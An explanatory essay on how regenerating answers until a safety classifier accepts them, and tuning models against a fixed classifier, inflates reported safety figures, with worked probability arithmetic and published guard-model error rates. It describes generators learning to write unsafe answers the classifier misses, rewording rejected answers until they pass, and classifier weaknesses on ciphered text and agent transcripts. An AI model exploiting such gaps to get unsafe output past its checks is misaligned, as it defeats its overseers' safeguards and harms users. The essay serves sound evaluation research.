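# Repeated resampling against a fixed safety classifier, and whether it overstates safety

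## How resampling and repeated tuning use a safety classifier

A safety classifier, also called a moderation model or guard model, is a model that reads a text and labels it safe or unsafe. Most current ones are themselves language models. Developers of chat assistants commonly use one to check the assistant's answers, so that an answer reaches the user only if the classifier accepts it. Developers also use these classifiers to evaluate assistants. They run the assistant on a set of test questions and report the pass rate, which is the share of answers that the classifier accepts. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI mentioned both uses in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, writing that a strong classifier of this kind helps with "moderating, evaluating, and guiding" language models.

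Some systems regenerate an answer until a safety classifier accepts it, and some developers repeatedly adjust their model while watching its pass rate on that classifier. In both cases, the classifier helps select the answers it also scores, so the pass rate may exceed the true share of safe answers.

### The two loops

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chat assistant, and a customer asks which cold remedies can be taken with paracetamol. The question is the prompt, and the language model that answers it is the generator. The generator picks its words partly at random, so it would write a somewhat different answer each time. Most answers are fine, but a few leave out that many cold remedies already contain paracetamol, and a customer who followed one could take a double dose.

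The classifier gives each answer a score, say from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the answer is more likely to be unsafe. It rejects any answer whose score reaches a threshold. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) writes the score of an output y as t(y) and the threshold as τ, so the classifier rejects y when t(y) ≥ τ. The paper's experiments use τ = 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe answers but also blocks more safe ones. A fixed classifier keeps the same weights and threshold while someone uses it to select outputs or models.

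In a regenerate loop, the system draws an answer and scores it with the safety classifier. If the score is below the threshold, the customer sees the answer. Otherwise the system discards it and draws another for the same prompt, repeating until an answer passes or the system reaches a retry limit. At the limit, depending on the design, the system either refuses with a stock message or shows the draw that scored best. Best-of-n is similar, but the system always draws n answers and keeps the one with the best score, rather than stopping at the first that passes.

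Developers repeatedly tune the assistant before customers use it. For example, a team runs 500 test prompts, and 465 of the answers (93%) pass the safety classifier. Someone rewords the assistant's standing instructions and reruns the same prompts. This time 471 answers pass, so the team keeps the new wording. The next change gives 462 passes, so the team drops it. After forty rounds, the pass rate is 98%. Statisticians call such choices adaptive because each depends on earlier results on the same data.

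### What a pass rate counts

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 unfiltered answers, 100 of them unsafe. The classifier wrongly accepts 10% of the unsafe answers and wrongly rejects 15% of the safe ones, which are roughly the error rates of a good current guard model.

| | Classifier accepts | Classifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 10 (misses) | 90 | 100 |
| Safe answers | 765 | 135 (false alarms) | 900 |
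| Total | 775 | 225 | 1,000 |

A miss is an unsafe answer that the classifier accepts, and the miss rate is the share of unsafe answers that it accepts, here 10 of 100. A false alarm is a safe answer that the classifier rejects. "False positive" means a false alarm in papers on guard models, but in papers on code and mathematics it means a wrong answer that a checker accepts, which is a miss. The pass rate is the share of all answers that the classifier accepts, here 775 of 1,000, or 77.5%. The residual unsafe share is the share of accepted answers that are unsafe, here 10 of 775, or about 1.3%.

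The pass rate in this table is well below the true 90% share of safe answers. With a single draw per prompt, the classifier understates this assistant's safety because false alarms outnumber misses.

If the system regenerates each rejected answer, and we assume for simplicity that every new draw comes from the same mix of answers, about 95% of prompts have an accepted answer after two attempts. After ten, all but about one in three million do. The unsafe share of accepted answers stays at 1.3% however many retries the system allows. The loop does help customers, because 98.7% of the answers they see are safe, compared with 90% from the raw generator. But the reported figure rises to nearly 100%, because the loop redraws the false alarms that used to lower it and leaves the misses in place.

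A worse generator would have nearly the same pass rate. If every answer it writes to a prompt is unsafe and the classifier accepts one in ten, a loop with fifty attempts still ends in an accepted answer 99.5% of the time, and all of those answers are unsafe. Given enough retries, the pass rate of a loop scored by its own classifier reflects the stopping rule and provides almost no information about the answers. If the system falls back on a stock refusal that the classifier also accepts, the pass rate is exactly 100%.

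Even without a loop, a pass rate carries little information when harm is rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, and hateful threats in 0.017%. These figures are for prompts, but suppose unsafe answers were as rare as the self-harm prompts, at 400 in a million. The classifier in the table would then pass 84.97% of answers. A classifier with the same false alarm rate that missed every unsafe answer would pass 85.01%.

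The residual unsafe share also has a weakness, because a system can lower it by refusing more. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, a study from Microsoft and the interpretability company Goodfire, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) write that their equivalent measure "can be improved mechanically by blocking more traffic". Their main safety figure is the number of harmful responses shown divided by the total number of conversations, including those that end in a block.

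### Two gaps and three mechanisms

The error in a reported safety figure splits into two parts:

reported pass rate − true safe share = (pass rate on the test prompts − pass rate on fresh prompts) + (pass rate on fresh prompts − true safe share)

The first bracket is the sampling gap, which compares two sets of prompts using the same classifier. The second is the classifier gap, which compares the classifier's verdicts with the truth. Suppose the classifier passes 98% of the pharmacy assistant's answers to the 500 test prompts and 95% of its answers to new customer questions, and pharmacists who read the answers to the new questions judge 91% of them safe. The sampling gap is 3 points and the classifier gap is 4, so the reported 98% is 7 points too high.

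Either gap can be negative. In the table above, the classifier gap is −12.5 points: 1 point of misses minus 13.5 points of false alarms. A positive gap and a negative one can also cancel, so a reported figure can match the truth even when the classifier is inaccurate. Testing on new prompts will reveal a sampling gap, but finding a classifier gap requires a better judge, such as human readers.

Three mechanisms act on these gaps:

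- Selection: a regenerate loop or best-of-n redraws the false alarms and keeps the misses, which pushes the classifier gap upward although neither model has changed.
- Adaptation to a finite set of prompts: a tuning loop keeps changes that happen to suit its 500 prompts, which widens the sampling gap and would do so even with a perfect classifier.
- Exploitation through training: a generator that training rewards for acceptance can learn to write the kinds of unsafe answer that the classifier misses, which raises the miss rate itself and so widens the classifier gap on every prompt, old or new.

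Ball and Haupt argue that training a generator to avoid the filter pushes its outputs towards the threshold, where small errors in the score change whether an output is flagged, and both misses and false alarms become more common.

Researchers call all three problems "overfitting", which can lead people to apply a remedy for one to another. Differential privacy, which limits how much one record in a data set can change the probability of any computed answer, might reduce adaptation to the prompts, but it does not test whether the classifier's verdicts are right.

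### Where the loops occur

Several toolkits for building applications on language models document a regenerate loop as a standard feature. The *Guardrails* manual page for LangChain4j, a Java toolkit, describes how a failed output check can trigger a "retry", which calls the model again with the same prompt, or a "reprompt", which adds a message to the prompt. By default, the toolkit checks at most two responses, the original and one retry. The page's sample code raises this limit to ten, and an application that reaches the limit gets an error instead of an answer. The new call also includes the rejected response, so a retry is not quite the independent draw assumed in the arithmetic above.

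The company Guardrails AI offers a similar option, called "reask", which its *Validator OnFail Actions* illustrates with a toy filter for toxic language. When the filter finds a forbidden word, the toolkit sends the model an error message that names the forbidden words and requests a new answer, up to the number of times the developer has set. An alternative, "refrain", returns nothing. In a worked example in the company's *Use on_fail actions*, the prompt requests a made-up person with an email address, and a detector flags the answer for containing personal data. After one re-ask the output passes, but it has placeholders where the name and address should be, so it is useless to the person who asked.

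Amazon Web Services' *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends a longer loop, in which developers validate a response, have the model rewrite it using the findings, and validate it again, typically for two to five rounds. After that, the application should return the best response with a warning, or a default message. The loop has the same structure as one built on a harm classifier, but its check uses formal logic to test the response against a company's own policy rules.

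These manuals document the feature and its defaults, but they contain no figures on how many deployed systems turn it on, or how many of those use a safety classifier as the check.

Hu and colleagues come closer to a real safety deployment. In their system, a second model rewrites any response that the filter flags, and the same filter screens the rewrite once. If the rewrite fails, the system blocks it. They say this guarantees "consistency with the deployed filter, not ground-truth safety", and they had people label the results. On their 1,250 test conversations, rewriting showed users the same number of harmful responses as plain blocking did, though they caution that the sample does not establish that the two are equivalent. For a public version of the system, they also tuned the rewriter's instructions automatically. An optimizer revised the instructions against the same filter that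 the rewrites had to pass, with a budget of 960 scoring calls for each part of the instructions it worked on. The team then evaluated on a different set of prompts and with separate graders, which is the way to check for both gaps.

Training recipes use the same filter-and-keep step. *STAR-S* (2026) has a model write out its reasoning about safety rules, and a moderation model keeps only the samples in which the first model refuses a harmful request or complies with a harmless one. The kept samples train the model that writes the next round's data. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) draws 64 answers to each of 5,000 prompts and takes its training targets from the answers that a majority of three guard models classifies as safe. The paper uses the same majority vote to compute its reported attack success rate. Because the test prompts are held out from training, the sampling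 gap should be small. But if the three models share a blind spot, it would affect both the training data and the reported rate, so the rate would not reveal it.

### How often guard models are wrong

The size of the classifier gap depends on error rates, which two recent comparisons report for many guard models. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on about 5,000 responses from four language models. It covers prompts, written reasoning and final responses, but only the figures for final responses are relevant here. The researchers work at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) and the oil company Aramco. KAUST funded the work with the help of a gift from Google, whose ShieldGemma is among the models tested. *AprielGuard* (2025), from the business software company ServiceNow, compared guard models, including ServiceNow's own, on 44,699 samples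 from public data sets.

| Guard model (maker) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B (Alibaba) | 10.6% | 14.8% | Wu and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 33% | 6% | *AprielGuard* |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose (Alibaba) | 13% | 9% | *AprielGuard* |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict (Alibaba) | 6% | 18% | *AprielGuard* |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B (OpenAI) | 14% | 14% | *AprielGuard* |
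| AprielGuard-8B (ServiceNow) | 11% | 11% | *AprielGuard* |

Wu and colleagues single out YuFeng-XGuard as the best balanced model on final responses. The two Qwen3Guard rows are one model with the same weights. It has a middle label, "controversial", which the strict setting counts as unsafe and the loose setting counts as safe. Switching from loose to strict halves the misses and doubles the false alarms. In a regenerate loop, a false alarm only leads to another draw, which is an argument for the strict setting.

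I would not read these numbers as fixed properties of the models.

 

Three AI models chose the truth labels in *TRACE* by majority vote, and people stepped in only where the models could not cite a passage supporting their label, so some of the measured error may come from wrong labels. The choice of test set affects measured error even more. Wu and colleagues found that Google's ShieldGemma models block large amounts of safe content, but in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the smallest ShieldGemma blocked over 98% of harmful medical questions and only 1.3% of harmless ones.

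Guard models do worse on harder material. ServiceNow also tested them on its own collection of agent transcripts, in which a language model plans and uses tools over many steps. Llama Guard 4 missed 79% of the unsafe cases and the strict Qwen3Guard missed 75%. ServiceNow's model missed 23%, but it had been trained on similar workflows. When Wu and colleagues looked only at prompts that hide a request in a cipher or an encoding such as Base64, YuFeng-XGuard's F1 score on final responses fell from 86% to 35%. The F1 score combines misses and false alarms into one figure, where 100% is perfect.

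Some published comparisons of guard models do not cover output checking. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ran guard models on 7,232 prompts in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models in the test. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. The benchmark scored only the users' prompts and left the assistant's response empty. A regenerate loop depends on how well a classifier judges responses, and in *TRACE* most of the guard models did worse on responses than on prompts.

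## What probability theory says about regenerating until an output passes

In the pharmacy example, every prompt draws on the same mix of safe and unsafe answers, so retrying leaves the unsafe share of accepted answers unchanged. Real prompts differ a great deal. A question about opening hours almost never gets a dangerous answer, while a request worded to extract one may get it nearly every time. Because of these differences, a regenerate loop delivers more unsafe answers than a system that tries once and then refuses.

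### One prompt, many draws

Take a single prompt, and let u be the chance that a fresh answer to it is unsafe. Let m be the classifier's miss rate and g its false-alarm rate. Assume for now that the draws are independent and that u, m and g stay the same from one draw to the next. A draw then has four possible results:

- unsafe and accepted, with chance um
- unsafe and rejected, with chance u(1 − m)
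- safe and accepted, with chance (1 − u)(1 − g)
- safe and rejected, with chance (1 − u)g

Adding the two accepted cases gives the chance s that a draw passes:

s = um + (1 − u)(1 − g)

The residual unsafe share is the unsafe part of that sum divided by the whole, um/s, which does not depend on the number of draws. An answer accepted on the ninth draw is as likely to be unsafe as one accepted on the first, because the loop discards each rejected answer and draws again from the same distribution. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), which filters a model's output at each step of generation, relies on the same fact, that the first accepted candidate is an exact sample from the original distribution restricted to what the filter accepts.

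The formula is easier to read as odds. The odds that an accepted answer is unsafe are

[u / (1 − u)] × [m / (1 − g)]

With m = 5% and g = 10%, the second factor is 1/18, so the classifier divides the odds of an unsafe answer by 18 in total, however many times the loop runs.

The chance of delivering an unsafe answer at all does depend on the retry limit. To deliver one on draw k, the loop must reject k − 1 draws and then accept an unsafe one, which has chance (1 − s)^(k−1) × um. Summing over N draws gives

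chance of an unsafe delivery within N tries = (um/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the residual share, and the second is the chance that at least one output passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a formula of the same form for the chance that a system checking its own work submits a correct answer.

With N = 1 the expression reduces to um, the chance of an unsafe delivery from a system that tries once and then refuses. With no limit on N it rises to um/s. The loop makes (1 − (1 − s)^N)/s draws on average, so the chance of an unsafe delivery is um multiplied by the average number of draws. A prompt that needs ten draws on average therefore carries ten times the risk of a single try.

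### An easy prompt and a hard one

Suppose again that m = 5% and g = 10%. This miss rate is lower than that of any guard model in the earlier table. Suppose also that 2% of draws are unsafe for an easy prompt and 95% for a hard one.

| | Easy prompt (u = 2%) | Hard prompt (u = 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a draw passes (s) | 88.3% | 9.25% |
| Unsafe deliveries, one try then refusal | 0.10% | 4.75% |
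| Unsafe deliveries, ten tries then refusal | 0.11% | 32% |
| Unsafe deliveries, no retry limit | 0.11% | 51% |
| Average draws with no retry limit | 1.13 | 10.8 |

On the easy prompt, retrying adds little risk. A system that tries only once refuses 11.7% of these requests, about five in six of them because of false alarms. Retrying turns those refusals into answers and adds about one unsafe answer per 7,500 requests.

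With one try on the hard prompt, 91% of requests are refused, which keeps unsafe deliveries down to 4.75%. Unlimited retries remove every refusal, and about half of the people who ask get an unsafe answer.

More draws make it likelier that a miss eventually reaches the user, but the classifier judges the tenth draw as well as the first. Even with a single draw, 51% of the answers that pass on the hard prompt are unsafe, though few answers pass. Redrawing cannot push the residual share for a prompt above um/s, so the harm comes from answering prompts that a single draw would usually have refused.

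The reported effect of retrying therefore depends on the denominator. On the hard prompt, retrying looks neutral per accepted answer, since 51% are unsafe in both systems, but it multiplies unsafe deliveries per request by almost eleven. Only the per-request figure matches how many people are exposed to harm.

Prompts this hard exist. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) tested three reasoning models on adversarial inputs, drawing up to 20 candidate continuations from each model and keeping the one with the best safety score. Even the best of 20 stayed below the safety threshold, and the paper concludes that safe continuations had almost no probability under the unmodified model. On such prompts, a loop limited to 20 attempts would mostly end in refusal, while an unlimited loop would run until the classifier wrongly accepted an unsafe output, because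 the model would produce almost no safe ones.

The residual share can also be large across a whole set of adversarial prompts. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) used Meta's Llama Guard 3 to filter answers to 714 harmful prompts. A separate classifier judged 9.1% of the single draws that passed to be unsafe. They call this share "contamination" and distinguish it from "amplification", the extra harm from keeping the accepted answer that ranks highest on a second score. Taking the first accepted answer, or a random one, causes no amplification. They also prove that the residual share is at most the classifier's mean squared error divided by the chance of acceptance (and by the square of the threshold, if the classifier gives graded scores). This bound rises as the chance of acceptance falls, which explains why a classifier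 with a low average error can still do badly on prompts where it accepts very little.

*SafeSpec* (2026) argues that ending in a fixed refusal whenever a safety score falls too low is too blunt, because if a model has any chance of writing a safe continuation, drawing K candidates raises the chance of finding at least one. This is right for easy prompts, and it is the reason to retry. But the paper counts a candidate as safe if it passes the paper's own threshold, so the probability in its argument is s, the chance that the classifier accepts a candidate. On the hard prompt, ten draws produce an accepted answer 62% of the time, and half of those answers are unsafe.

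Besides redrawing, *SafeSpec* returns to an earlier step and has the model reflect before it continues, which changes the distribution being sampled. Plain redrawing leaves u unchanged, but if a change of this kind cut u on the hard prompt from 95% to 20% without affecting the classifier's error rates, the residual share would fall from 51% to 1.4%.

### Why averages hide the hard prompts

Now suppose that 1% of a service's traffic consists of hard prompts and the rest is easy. With one try followed by refusal, the unsafe deliveries are

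0.99 × 0.10% + 0.01 × 4.75% ≈ 0.15% of requests

With no retry limit they are

0.99 × 0.11% + 0.01 × 51% ≈ 0.63% of requests

Retrying has more than quadrupled the number of unsafe answers, and almost all of the increase comes from 1% of requests. But the service's log shows that every delivered answer passed, and the pass rate has risen from 87.5% to 100%.

Even a careful team could miss this by averaging u across prompts before applying the formula. Across all traffic, 2.93% of draws are unsafe. Putting that average into um/s gives a residual share of 0.17%, which would suggest that unlimited retries add very little, but the true share is nearly four times higher. The formula holds for one prompt at a time, and um/s climbs steeply as u approaches 1, so its value at the average u is well below its average over prompts.

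The same error can occur in an audit. If the team draws one answer per test prompt and has people read the ones that pass, they will find 0.17% unsafe, because the classifier rejects most answers to hard prompts before anyone reads them. With the loop on, every hard prompt ends in an accepted answer, and hard prompts' share of accepted answers grows from about 0.1% to 1%. The audit result is accurate for single draws, but to measure the unsafe rate under regeneration, the team would have to review answers produced by the loop.

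Real guard models would do worse than this example. At the error rates in the earlier table, the strict setting of Qwen3Guard divides the odds of an unsafe answer by about 14, the loose setting by 7, and Llama Guard 4 by less than 3. On the hard prompt, 58%, 73% and 87% of the answers that pass would still be unsafe.

Error rates also vary by prompt, which a miss rate measured over a whole test set doesn't show. Suppose the classifier misses 20% of unsafe answers to the hard prompts instead of 5%, perhaps because the answers are in a cipher or an unusual language. One try then delivers an unsafe answer to 19% of hard requests, and unlimited retries do so for 81%. The rates over all requests are 0.29% and 0.92%. If the miss rate on hard prompts were only 1%, unlimited retries would deliver unsafe answers to 17% of hard requests and 0.29% of all requests.

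Whether misses become more or less common as material gets harder is an empirical question. Iyengar found that the error rates of language-model judges changed with task difficulty, which made forecasts based on pooled rates badly wrong. In one case, a model that checked software patches was more lenient on easy problems, which would make misses rarer on hard ones. For safety classifiers, the earlier figures on ciphers and agent transcripts suggest more misses on hard material, but I know of no reason why this should always be so.

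In the worst case, the generator writes only unsafe answers to a prompt, and an unlimited loop eventually delivers one. A better classifier only makes the loop run longer, from an average of 20 draws at a miss rate of 5% to 100 at a rate of 1%. With a limit of ten tries, the same improvement cuts the chance of delivering an unsafe answer from 40% to under 10%. A low miss rate therefore protects users on such prompts only if the number of tries is limited.

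### How far acceptance can move the outputs

The loop's effect can also be measured by how far it moves the generator's distribution of answers, usually with KL divergence. This is the average, over answers drawn from the distribution after selection, of the logarithm of each answer's probability after selection divided by its probability before. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For a loop with no retry limit the calculation is short. Rejected answers drop to probability zero. Every accepted answer keeps its old probability divided by s, so that the total is again 1. The ratio is 1/s for every answer that can still occur, and the average of its logarithm is therefore exactly

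KL divergence = −ln s

That comes to 0.12 nats for the easy prompt and 2.4 nats for the hard one. No answer can become more than 1/s times as likely as it was, which is 1.13 times on the easy prompt and 10.8 times on the hard one. More retries cannot raise this limit, but drawing more candidates in best-of-n can, because it keeps raising the score an answer needs to win.

A small divergence is weak evidence of safety, though, because it depends only on how often the classifier accepts, not on whether it is right. If a prompt has no unsafe answers and the classifier wrongly rejects 90.75% of the safe ones, the loop shifts the distribution by the same 2.4 nats as on the hard prompt but delivers no unsafe answers. Averaging over traffic makes the divergence even less informative. In the mix with 1% hard prompts, the average divergence is 0.15 nats, compared with 0.12 if every prompt were easy,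 but unsafe deliveries are more than five times as common.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) proved a related bound and drew a similar warning from it. They asked how much a filter, by changing a language model's probabilities, could raise its loss per token on a given document. Loss per token is the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token, or word piece, of the document.

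Their filter accepts every text on the right side of its threshold and accepts the others with a small probability ε, so that the loop cannot run forever. Let c be the chance that the filter accepts a particular document and Z the average chance over everything the model writes. After filtering, the document's probability is its old probability times c/Z. Since c is at least ε and Z is at most 1, the new probability is at least ε times the old one. Taking logarithms and dividing by the document's length of n tokens gives the result:

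rise in loss per token ≤ −(1/n) ln ε

This bound uses the minimum acceptance rate, ε, not the average, which is called Z here and s above. A strict filter never lets a rejected text through, so ε is zero and the bound is infinite. A softened filter can give a very tight bound. If ε is one in a hundred million and the document has 500 tokens, the loss rises by at most 0.037 per token, compared with a normal loss of about 2.4. The bound limits the total increase for the document, so the limit per token falls as the document gets longer.

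Welbl and colleagues warn about this dilution using a hypothetical classifier that flags every text mentioning female actors. A model filtered with it would almost never write about them, yet its loss per token on such texts would barely change. They conclude that "small loss gaps do not automatically imply low bias", and their experiments measured such gaps for several social groups. The hard prompts raise the same problem in a different measure, since a change that is small on average can be very large for one topic or kind of request.

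### What a retry limit buys

A limit of N tries changes how often each prompt gets an answer but not the prompt's residual share. Easy prompts usually pass on the first or second draw, so the limit rarely affects them, and the requests still in the loop after several rejections are mostly hard ones.

Bayes' rule shows how quickly this happens. In the traffic above, 1% of requests are hard. Among requests whose first draw the classifier rejected, 7% are hard. The share rises to 38% after two rejections, 82% after three, and 97% after four. If u is known, a rejection gives no information about the next draw. But the system does not know u, and each rejection is evidence that u is high.

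| Tries allowed | Requests refused | Unsafe deliveries, of all requests | Unsafe share of answers accepted on the last try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.15% | 0.17% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 0.20% | 0.53% |
| 3 | 0.91% | 0.24% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 0.70% | 0.28% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.62% | 0.31% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.38% | 0.43% | 51% |
| No limit | 0% | 0.63% | 51% |

The second try is worthwhile because it produces answers to another 10% of all requests, and only about one in 190 of those answers is unsafe. The fifth try produces answers to fewer than one additional request in a thousand, and 41% of those answers are unsafe.

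Another try is worthwhile as long as the expected good from the safe answers it adds exceeds the expected harm from the unsafe ones. If one unsafe answer does as much harm as 100 safe answers do good, this traffic justifies two tries. At a ratio of ten to one, it justifies three, and at one to one, it justifies six. These numbers ignore the cost of computation, which would only lower them.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) applies a model of this kind to a system that redraws programs until one passes a set of tests. In the model, whose values come from measurements of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy. A draw is right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and the tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, a single rejection raises the chance that the task is hard from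 42% to 83%. The best number of tries is three or fewer, even if computation is free. If a wrong program does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number is zero. This model has a far larger share of hard tasks than the traffic above and a much more lenient check, so retries stop being useful sooner.

Limiting the number of tries also caps the chance of delivering an unsafe answer, even if u is unknown. Each try delivers an unsafe answer with chance at most um, so N tries do so with chance at most N × um. Since u cannot exceed 1, this is at most N × m. For any prompt with a 5% miss rate, however hostile, a limit of two tries keeps this chance to at most 10%. With a limit of 20, the bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

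*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that depends on the limit in the same way, for a system meant to keep a chatbot on its subject. The system uses a small second model trained only on text about that subject. It accepts an answer if the answer's probability under the main model is not too far above its probability under the small one, and otherwise redraws, up to T times, before it abstains. The chance that the system produces any particular answer is at most T times a certain quantity, so raising T from one to ten makes the guarantee ten times weaker. That quantity depends on the answer and the small model but not on the user's prompt, so the bound holds even when someone designs the prompt as an attack.

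What a system does when it reaches its retry limit matters as much as the limit itself. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), which draws from several models and accepts what enough of them find probable, abstains after its last round. The paper notes that a system that always abstained would count as perfectly safe, so a safety figure for such a system means little without its abstention rate. *Value-Filtered Decoding* instead falls back on the candidate with the best score, even though the filter rejected it. If a whole-answer loop did that on the hard prompt, 38% of requests would reach the fallback after ten tries, and over 99% of rejected draws on that prompt are unsafe. Unless the best-scoring draw were much better than a typical one, the share of requests that receive an unsafe answer would rise from 32% to about 70%.

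In tasks with many steps, the errors that pass the check accumulate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyses a system that checks each intermediate result, keeps the first one that passes, and ends the task after R rejections at any step. If all earlier results are correct, the next step produces a correct accepted result with probability at least (1 − ρ^R)(1 − α), where ρ is the probability that an attempt fails the check and α is an upper bound on the share of accepted results that are wrong. More retries bring the first factor closer to 1 but don't change the second. If 1% of accepted results are wrong at each step, a twenty-step task has an 18% chance of at least one error, even if no step runs out of retries.

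Repeated requests and feedback can both weaken a limit on tries in practice. A user who gets a refusal can send the prompt again, which starts a new loop. Five requests with a limit of two tries allow ten draws, so the limit protects against a persistent user only if the system also counts repeated requests. The toolkits described earlier also show the generator its rejected answer or an error message, so later draws are not independent of earlier ones. This feedback may lower u, as when a model corrects a real mistake, or raise m, as when a model rewords an unsafe answer until the classifier no longer recognises it. Wachi and colleagues suggest that procedures which steer towards a high safety score may amplify the filter's errors more than independent draws do, but they leave the size of that effect open, and it cannot be calculated from the formulas above.

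## Statistical theory of reusing one evaluation set

A regenerate loop selects among answers to one prompt, while a tuning loop selects among models by their scores on the same set of prompts. The risk in a tuning loop is the sampling gap, which can arise even if the classifier is never wrong. Its size depends on how many models the team tries, but much more on how the team uses each score to choose the next one.

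### The model of adaptive data analysis

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its standard form. The test set is a sample of n prompts drawn independently from a population. An analyst wants to know averages over the population but can only learn about it through the sample. Each question is a function q that assigns every prompt a number between 0 and 1. The correct answer is the average of q over the population, and the usual estimate is its average over the sample.

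In a tuning loop, q(x) is 1 if the classifier accepts the model's answer to prompt x and 0 if it rejects it. Each model the team tries is therefore one question, and the reply is that model's pass rate on the test set. Each question may depend on all earlier questions and replies. The aim is for every reply to be within some margin of the right answer with high probability, whatever strategy the analyst follows. The survey *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) lists iterative model development among the workflows that fit this description.

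The theory assumes that prompts are drawn independently, but people often write safety prompts by hand or generate them from templates. If a set of 1,000 prompts contains ten near-copies from each of 100 templates, it may carry little more information than 100 independent prompts, and the margins below would be up to three times as wide.

The model's answers are also partly random, so a score depends on luck in both the choice of prompts and the wording of the answers on that run. Running the chosen model again on the same prompts removes the luck in the wording but not the luck in the prompts. Measuring the luck in the prompts requires new prompts.

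### Three cases with 1,000 prompts

Take one model, chosen before anyone looks at the test set. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its pass rate on n prompts differs from the population rate by more than ε:

chance of a larger error ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right side to 5% and solving gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With n = 1,000 this is 0.043, so the measured pass rate is within 4.3 points of the true one with at least 95% confidence. The margin is this wide because the inequality has to hold for every possible pass rate, including 50%, where scores vary most. If the true rate is 95%, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or 0.69 points, and the usual 95% margin is about 1.4 points.

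Now let the team write down 100 models in advance and test them all. The chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the 100 separate chances, which statisticians call the union bound:

chance that any of k scores has a larger error ≤ 2k exp(−2nε²)

Solving again gives ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n), which is 6.4 points for k = 100 models. The joint margin grows slowly with the number of models, because k enters only through its logarithm. For 10,000 models it would be 8.0 points.

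These margins limit how wrong a score can be but don't give the average error of the winning score. Suppose that all 100 models have a true pass rate of 95% and fail independently of each other. Each score then varies around 95% with a standard deviation of 0.69 points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 1.7 points (2.5 × 0.69). The winner therefore scores about 96.7%, failing on 33 or 34 prompts where a typical model fails on 50. On new prompts it would pass 95%, like the others.

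At a pass rate of 95%, a gap of 1.7 points understates the failure rate by a third. If the team retests the winner on 1,000 fresh prompts, its score will probably drop, but a drop of 1.7 points would be hard to distinguish from chance, because the difference between any fixed model's scores on two sets of that size has a standard deviation of about 1 point.

The pharmacy team's pass rate on 500 prompts rose from 93% to 98% in forty rounds. The best of forty equally good models with a true pass rate of 93% would score only about 95.4%, so picking the luckiest result does not explain the whole rise. Either some of the changes really helped, or lucky gains from different rounds added up.

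### How adaptive choices add luck together

Picking a winner uses the scores only once, at the end. An analyst who uses them to build the next model can distort the results far more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives a simple demonstration, based on data-science competitions in which entrants submit a list of guessed labels, each 0 or 1, and receive the share that is right. An entrant who knows nothing about the task submits random lists, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each label. The arithmetic is simpler if the entrant flips every label in a list that scores below 50% instead of discarding it, so that a score of 49% becomes 51%.

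With 1,000 hidden labels, a random list scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.58 points. Its average distance from 50%, in either direction, is 0.8 times that, or 1.26 points. After the flips, every list scores at least 50%, and the average is 51.26%.

On average, 51.26 of the 100 votes on a single label are right, with a standard deviation of 5. The mean is therefore about a quarter of a standard deviation above an even split. Because the number of right votes is roughly normally distributed, the majority is right about 60% of the time, so the combined list scores about 60% on the 1,000 labels. Its true accuracy is 50%, because the entrant has learned nothing that would help with any other label.

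| Random lists submitted | Score of the best single list | Score of the combined vote | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 99% | 50% |

The best single list's lead over 50% grows only like √(log k / n) with the number of lists k, because finding a luckier list gets steadily harder. The vote improves faster because it uses the luck in every list. The entrant learns from each score whether that list is above or below 50%, which shifts the vote toward the correct answer by about 1/√n per label. Over k lists these shifts add up to something proportional to k/√n, while the random disagreement between the votes grows only like √k. The ratio of the two is proportional to √(k/n). For moderate k the lead is about (1/π) × √(k/n), so 25 reported scores on 1,000 labels are enough for a false lead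 of 5 points.

Blum and Hardt ran their version on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The public score of the combined list became strongly biased, while its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%.

Dwork and colleagues give a variant that looks more like ordinary research. An analyst has n records with d attributes, all pure noise, and wants a weighted sum of the attributes with a high average. The analyst checks whether each attribute's sample average is positive or negative, then gives all the attributes weights of equal size with matching signs. The true average of this sum is zero, but its sample average is √(2d/(πn)), which is 0.25 standard deviations for 100 attributes and 1,000 records. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because people usually improve things by checking which factors help and combining those.

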